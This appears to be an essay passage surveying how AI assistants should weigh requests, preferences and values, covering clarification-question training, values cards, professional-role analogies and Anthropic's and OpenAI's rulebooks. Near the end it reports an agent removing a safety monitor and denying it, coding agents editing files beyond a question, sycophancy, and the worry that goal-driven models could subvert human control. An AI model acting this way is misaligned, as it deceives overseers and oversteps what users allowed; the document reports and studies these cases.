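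In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One answer supplies code immediately but makes several assumptions, such as that common words should be removed. Another asks which method the user prefers. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the first answer higher, but the second received a higher longer-term reward and led to code that passed every test.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in this way, then had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with either the trained model or an untrained version. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it also did so on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o, and some users complained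 that it asked for information they had already given. The training also rewarded the model for engaging conversation, which isn't the same as being helpful.

Later methods try to reward only useful questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models merely told to ask questions either asked every time or asked vague ones. Their training gives one reward for asking only when a request is ambiguous and another based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages, so that training favors saving the user effort.

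Pranav M R and colleagues start with detailed descriptions of photographs. They hide some of the details, turn the rest into a short request for an image, and reward an assistant for recovering the missing details by questioning a simulated user. Allowed one question per hidden detail, a small model recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it couldn't ask anything, training made almost no difference, so it had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better. When it could decide when to stop asking, it stopped too early and recovered less.

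In one test, 76 people each looked at a photograph and tried to get an assistant to recreate it, answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 for the untrained one, and the results matched the photographs better. Each round with the trained assistant took 440 seconds instead of 534, although its questions were longer.

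These participants had the picture in front of them, so they could look up any answer. But a student asked whether her essay should sound confident or modest may have no answer yet. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to preferences that are uncertain or still changing. They also argue that clarifying questions can give users more authorship of the result, by returning decisions to them that the assistant would otherwise make. That would be a reason to ask even when the assistant could have guessed correctly. But people would rather leave some decisions to the assistant, and asking about those just gives them more work.

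### Learning a person's values directly

An assistant could ask fewer questions if it already knew what a person cares about. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes interviewing people to find out. It defines values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding criteria that are merely a means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, which is just a practical requirement, but her preference for a place quiet enough for a real conversation may reflect something she values.

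A chatbot asks the person what she pays attention to in a difficult choice. If she answers with a slogan, it asks what the slogan is meant to protect, or asks about a time when she lived by it. It then writes a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of what she attends to, and she edits the card until it fits. Two people who both say "honesty" may end up with different cards, because one attends to how strong the evidence for a claim is and the other to how someone might misunderstand it.

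Klingefjord and colleagues combine the cards of many people into a *moral graph*. A language model writes stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants judge whether that person became wiser. A link between two values means that most participants thought the move made the person wiser in a particular kind of situation. Merging values across people matters less for an assistant with a single user, but linking values to situations is still useful, because a person may put honesty first in one situation and tact first in another.

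Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans on three topics, including abortion, and the median participant took 15 minutes. Of the participants, 97% ended up with a card and 89.1% felt well represented. People approved of cards written for another topic about as often (38.3%) as cards written for their own (38.2%). The researchers take this as a sign that the cards apply widely, though it could also mean that some are too general to guide an assistant. The ratings show that people liked the process, but not that an assistant with their cards would serve them better. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's biases can affect the results, since it writes the stories participants judge. The interviews also draw out personal history, which someone discussing abortion may not want a company to keep.

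Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and many colleagues, including Klingefjord and Lowe, later generalized the idea in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They call for "thick" models of value and want to align institutions as well as AI with them. A values card is thicker than a preference comparison because it records what someone looks for in a choice, not just which option she picked. A comparison might show that the student prefers one paragraph to another, while a card might record that she looks for sentences she would say aloud. An assistant could apply the card to a paragraph she has never seen.

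*Behavior Latticing* infers people's motives from their computer use, without an interview. Its system, DAWN, takes screenshots as people work, and a model describes what they are doing. Another model looks for patterns and tensions within each day, suggests motives that would explain them, and then repeats this across days. When the person starts a task, DAWN retrieves the two most relevant conclusions and proposes ways to help. It proposed splitting a report into small steps with breaks for someone who switched between apps when the work felt uncertain. A version without these conclusions proposed an outline.

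Nine people rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. DAWN's statements scored 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, while those of an earlier system that mostly recorded facts scored −0.37. For accuracy, DAWN scored 1.30 and the earlier system 1.72, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second study, 12 people thought DAWN's proposals met their underlying needs better than proposals based only on the task (4.60 versus 3.84 out of 7) and found both equally useful in the moment. Most of these ratings were of proposals that had not been carried out. When DAWN carried out a sample, it completed 72% of the actions, and the quality was middling.

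DAWN's mistakes were often judgments about how people ought to live. It treated one participant's cooking with friends as a threat to his research, and he wondered, "do I have a problem?" He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad. Another participant felt the system had misjudged her because it had observed her only during spring break. A third said some conclusions seemed "dramatized". People can find a striking explanation of someone's behavior convincing even when it is wrong, so the ratings for depth are weaker evidence than they seem.

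Screenshots also raise more serious privacy problems than interviews. They can capture medical records, bank details and messages from people who never agreed to take part. DAWN discards images that show sensitive web addresses, and the researchers used services that promised to keep the data private or not to store it, but they still warn that others could use the method for surveillance or persuasion. With a values card, a person decides what to reveal and can correct the result before anyone uses it.

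An assistant can also use what it infers to decide what to ask. If it concludes from the student's history that she asks for finished text when she is anxious about starting, it can ask whether she would like to write the first paragraph together.

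## Can the role of a good assistant settle the question?

A good writing tutor might also offer to write the first paragraph with the student, but she might find the same offer presumptuous from a secretary, whose job is to type what she dictates. The familiar standards of their jobs tell the tutor and the secretary how far to look past her request, so neither needs a theory of wellbeing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI assistant with the norms of its role in the same way, instead of with one person's requests, preferences or values.

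### From preferences to a role

They reject the view that an AI is aligned with a person to the extent that it satisfies her preferences. That view treats her preferences as fixed, complete, and independent of the setting and other people. The student's preferences are none of these. She wanted coaching last month and wants finished text tonight. She doesn't yet know which story should open the essay, and her eventual preference may depend on who will read the essay and what her grandmother thinks.

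Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single reward function can capture everything she cares about, because she may have no fixed way to trade off goals such as winning the scholarship and becoming a writer. They would therefore use learned rewards only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

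Her preferences would still count, since an assistant that ignored them wouldn't be a good one. They would count roughly as a client's wishes do for an accountant, who also has other standards to meet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the assistant's role to negotiate those standards, and they expect the standards to differ between systems. Until the standards are set, the proposal doesn't determine what the assistant should do about tonight's essay.

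*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, identifies the parties whose interests such a description has to balance: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. On this view, an assistant is misaligned if it unduly favors one of them at another's expense. Inventing a family tragedy for the scholarship essay would favor the student over society. Stretching out the conversation to earn more money would favor the developer over the student. An account based only on her preferences would miss the first fault, and might miss the second if she enjoyed the conversation.

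### Four kinds of doctor

The debate over a professional's role is much older in medicine. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel describe four ways a doctor might work with a 43-year-old woman who has breast cancer. She has recently divorced and gone back to work, and she has to choose between treatments that would affect her body and her time differently.

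A *paternalistic* doctor decides what is best for a patient with cancer and tells her the facts that will encourage her to agree. An *informative* doctor sets out every option with its risks and carries out the one she picks. An *interpretive* doctor helps her work out what she wants, for instance by pointing out that she wants to fight the cancer but also to keep some energy for her new life. A *deliberative* doctor also discusses which of the values at stake in her treatment are most worth pursuing. He may try to persuade her but doesn't pressure her.

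| Model | What the doctor assumes | Level served | What an assistant would do for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | what is good for the patient is clear without asking her | need or wellbeing | send the outline and mention only facts that favor it |
| Informative | she knows what she values and lacks only facts | her intention, or an informed preference that she forms herself | describe the interview and both kinds of help, then provide the one she picks |
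| Interpretive | her values are unclear to her or in conflict | her values as they are | ask what she hopes to get from writing, and say which kind of help seems to fit |
| Deliberative | her values are open to discussion | values she might come to hold | argue that learning to write is worth a harder evening, then let her choose |

The Emanuels object to the informative model because people often don't have fixed values, and they cite Frankfurt's point that people can want to change what they want. An interpretive doctor can handle this, but one who is short of time may bring in his own values while claiming to express the patient's. This is a milder form of what Berlin feared from rulers who claim to speak for someone's real self. The Emanuels consider the deliberative model ideal but accept that circumstances can call for another, such as the paternalistic model in an emergency. Critics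 of the deliberative model reply that patients go to a doctor for treatment, not for advice on what to care about.

That reply is stronger against an AI assistant. The Emanuels' doctor discusses only values that bear on health, and the patient knows she is seeing a doctor. A general-purpose assistant that deliberated like this could question the student's choice of career, her friendships and her taste in prose. The argument for deliberation is strongest when the person has chosen something like a coach and so knows which of her values are up for discussion.

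So even within one profession, the role doesn't determine the level at which to defer. The four models do suggest what that level should depend on. If the student knows what she wants and is missing a fact, the informative model is enough. If she keeps switching between asking for coaching and asking for finished text and can't say why, an interpretive question would help her more than another fact.

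### The fiduciary's duty

Lawyers, trustees and doctors are often *fiduciaries*, people who hold power over someone else's affairs and must use it loyally and carefully for that person's benefit. Treating an assistant as a fiduciary would not settle the level at which it should defer, because fiduciaries defer at different levels. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must abide by the client's decisions about the aims of the case, consult the client about the means, and give candid advice, which may include moral considerations. A trustee follows the terms of the trust and usually may not hand over the money early just because the beneficiary asks.

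An assistant modeled on a lawyer would warn the student about the interview and then write the essay. One modeled on a trustee might hold her to last month's instruction. Adults hire lawyers to pursue their own ends, while trusts often exist to limit what a beneficiary can do. The lawyer is therefore the better model unless the student has clearly asked for a trustee.

Fiduciaries share a duty of loyalty. A lawyer, for example, may not steer a client toward a longer case to collect more fees. The same duty would forbid an assistant from prolonging a conversation to increase its developer's revenue, whether it deferred to requests, preferences or values. A client can sue a lawyer who breaches this duty, and a professional body can revoke the lawyer's license. No such body oversees AI assistants, and so far the companies that build them have mostly written the standards for the role themselves.

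### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes in detail how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority over its other guidance. When the company writes about Claude's values, it means the standards Claude should act on, including moral ones.

To help someone well, Claude is supposed to consider five things. *Immediate desires* are what the person wants from this exchange, read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want new content. *Final goals* are the aims behind the request. Someone who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them. *Background desiderata* are standards the person wouldn't think to state, such as staying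 in the same programming language. *Autonomy* is the person's right to make decisions about their own life, and *wellbeing* includes how they will do in the long run.

These five considerations correspond fairly closely to the levels of request, intention, value and wellbeing. Anthropic asks Claude to balance all five rather than pick one, and gives some guidance on how. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should generally lean toward her autonomy. Claude may rely on what a person would think in one important respect, which is that she can depend on Claude if she would endorse doing so on reflection. For example, many people who ask for code don't want to learn programming, though some do. Claude also may not deliver weaker work while pretending to do its best, which rules out the diluted essay.

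Anthropic also appeals to a role. It suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways an AI differs from a human. Such a professional stays within the scope of the task and says when a plan looks mistaken, but respects the client's decision.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) relies more on ranking who may instruct the model. It sorts instructions into five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. A higher level overrides a lower one, and a later message overrides an earlier one at the same level. Guidelines are defaults that even a hint from the user can override, and OpenAI puts as many instructions as possible at this level to avoid being paternalistic. The model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. It may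 push back, but the user makes the final decision, and the model may not pursue goals that nobody gave it.

OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec in December 2025 and published the current version on October 29, 2026. The current version is organized around five principles, which OpenAI calls values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they have to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency here means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes following the relevant social and professional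 norms, so the role of a professional appears in the Model Spec too. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, compared the model to "a high-integrity human assistant".

OpenAI's new text addresses the conflict between levels by warning against two opposite faults (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model that takes instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, fails people in cases they didn't foresee. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model, which it now calls GPT, to consider how the user might respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. GPT can use this forecast of the user's informed preference to choose what to tell them, but it must not act as if they had already made that decision.

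KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of the Model Spec on what a model remembers. Under this section, GPT should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and a preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. A request made in one setting doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so. Information can also be inappropriate for a different audience. In OpenAI's example, a woman has told GPT that she is pregnant, and a draft message to her colleagues must not reveal it. By the same reasoning, if the student once mentioned her grandmother's illness while asking for medical information, GPT should not disclose it to a scholarship committee without checking with her.

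### The essay and a bug

Suppose the committee allows help with writing, and the student asks her assistant for finished text at nine in the evening, after telling it last month to withhold it. Under OpenAI's rules, her later instruction overrides her earlier one. The new Model Spec includes the example of a user who might recognize that a harder choice better serves their deeper commitments, so GPT could remind her of what she said last month and mention the interview. If she still wants the essay, GPT should write it.

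Claude has no such rule about which of her instructions takes priority. What she said last month is good evidence that she would not, on reflection, endorse relying on Claude for her essays, and Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to her long-term flourishing. Her autonomy and the deadline favor writing the essay. A conscientious professional probably wouldn't refuse her three hours before midnight, so Claude would most likely remind her of what she said and then write it. On a free Sunday, Claude could more easily start by coaching her, while GPT would have to explain itself and then follow the request.

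The gap is smaller for the coding request. A developer asks an agent to hide an error so that a checkout page stops crashing. The agent thinks the error should be fixed at its source, and it also notices a mistake in the page's tax calculation. Anthropic's examples nearly settle this case. Claude should voice its concern, make the fix the developer's way, and report the tax mistake without necessarily correcting it. GPT would do much the same, because the developer gave an explicit instruction and OpenAI wants the model to control side effects. Mowshowitz reports that the rule on side effects has changed from a root rule to a user-level default, so a developer can tell GPT to repair whatever it finds.

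The two companies therefore agree on most of what a good assistant does. It considers what the person means beyond the literal wording, raises any concerns and then usually lets the person decide. They differ when a person's considered wishes conflict with her latest request. OpenAI has a rule for that case, which makes GPT easier to predict, while Anthropic leaves it to Claude's judgment, which could suit the person better or worse depending on how good that judgment is.

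### Obedience or character

Some critics think Anthropic's approach is the more dangerous one. A commenter in *Claude's new constitution*, a LessWrong discussion, reports that several acquaintances prefer a model that just obeys orders. They argue that training a model to have long-term goals makes it easier for the model to conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good, even if it has some absolute limits. A model that only carries out its current instructions has no greater good to appeal to. OpenAI takes a similar position in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue on their own.

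The argument applies on a small scale to the student. An assistant that wants her to become a writer has a reason to work around her request for finished text, while one that only wants to carry out her decisions does not. The more the first assistant cares, the stronger its reason becomes.

Anthropic replies in part that it puts human oversight ahead of Claude's other values, so Claude should not resist correction even when it thinks it is right. The company also worries about what a model learns from following rules it doesn't understand. If Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping them. And a model that had learned only to obey would have nothing else to restrain it if it stopped obeying.

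Neither side has shown which kind of training holds up better under pressure. A model has to learn to prioritize oversight, just as it has to learn to obey. The contrast has narrowed in one respect, since OpenAI now asks GPT to understand values as well as instructions. But Mowshowitz thinks the companies' documents have moved further apart in form, with OpenAI writing rules of action and Anthropic describing a character. He regrets that OpenAI dropped its sections on loving humanity and being curious, which the company had treated as matters of style.

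A human role offers a partial solution. A good lawyer can care how a client's life goes without trying to improve it against the client's wishes. Whether training can reliably produce that combination in a model is an empirical question.

### Whose idea of a good assistant?

Lawfare, a publication on law and security, objects to what Claude's constitution contains. It counts at least fourteen competing values that Claude must weigh, in no particular order, and calls the document "WEIRD", social scientists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Individual privacy, self-determination and individual wellbeing all make the single person the basic unit of moral concern.

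Anthropic wants Claude to respect the student's right to decide things within her own life, but families differ on whether writing about her grandmother's illness is her decision alone. In many families, an illness belongs to the whole family, and a granddaughter would not tell strangers about it without asking. An assistant that treats the story as the student's to use has already taken a position on whose decision it is.

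Defenders can rightly say that a norm of autonomy leaves her free to consult her family and do as they wish, but it still treats the family's authority as something she grants. Anthropic also asks Claude to act in ways that people with many different outlooks could reasonably accept, which might mean asking whether her grandmother would mind. OpenAI's principle of human agency is open to the same objection as Anthropic's list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer it by having the people affected negotiate the norms, and by allowing many assistants with different norms. Neither company negotiated its rulebook this way, though OpenAI has asked the public what it disagrees with in the new version.

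Human professionals also weigh duties that nobody has ranked, but they have years of cases and colleagues to guide them. Good examples could give a model some of that guidance. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec, several principles would support the same answer, so a model can learn little from them about hard cases.

### Do the models follow the rules?

A role guides an assistant only if training makes the assistant fit it. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, as it also said in the October 2025 version. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before updating the Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

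The most systematic outside test is *SpecEval* (2025), which checked 16 models from six developers against more than a hundred statements in the developers' published rules. It generated prompts aimed at each statement and had the developers' models judge the answers. Compliance gaps reached 20%. The study cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example of a gap, since OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy. Using a company's own model as the judge is lenient, because the model may misread a rule the same way when answering and grading. The tests also predate the models and rulebooks of 2026.

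Newer experiments test conduct that both rulebooks cover, though the researchers didn't design them as tests of compliance. Lim and Neo found that coding agents edit files when a user has only asked a question, which goes beyond their instructions. The study of caregivers by Mishra and colleagues is more troubling for the idea of a role. Both companies give great weight to whose decision something is, yet the models deferred almost as readily to a patient's adult child as to the patient. They deferred to whoever was asking, which can look like respect for autonomy when the person asking is also the person affected.

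### What users say they want

If the people who use an assistant should have a say in its role, their views are relevant evidence. OpenAI had members of the public rank answers to prompts and compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply the Model Spec. The rankings largely agreed. But OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the document. People who rank answers are also judging the quality of each answer, and may want something different from an assistant in their own lives.

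For *What 81,000 People Want from AI* (2026), Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask Claude users about their hopes and fears. Many first said they wanted to get more done at work. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families or fewer chores. People also worried about losing the ability to think for themselves. Claude users who chose to take part don't represent the public. Their hopes for AI in general also don't settle how an assistant should treat a particular request.

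We can still learn something about method from the interviews. A person who asks for speed may want an evening with her family, and she may also be afraid of forgetting how to write. An assistant that acts on her request for speed will do the work for her, while one that acts on her fear will make her practice. The interviewer learned about people's deeper wishes by asking a follow-up question, much as an interpretive doctor would, and the people answered for themselves.
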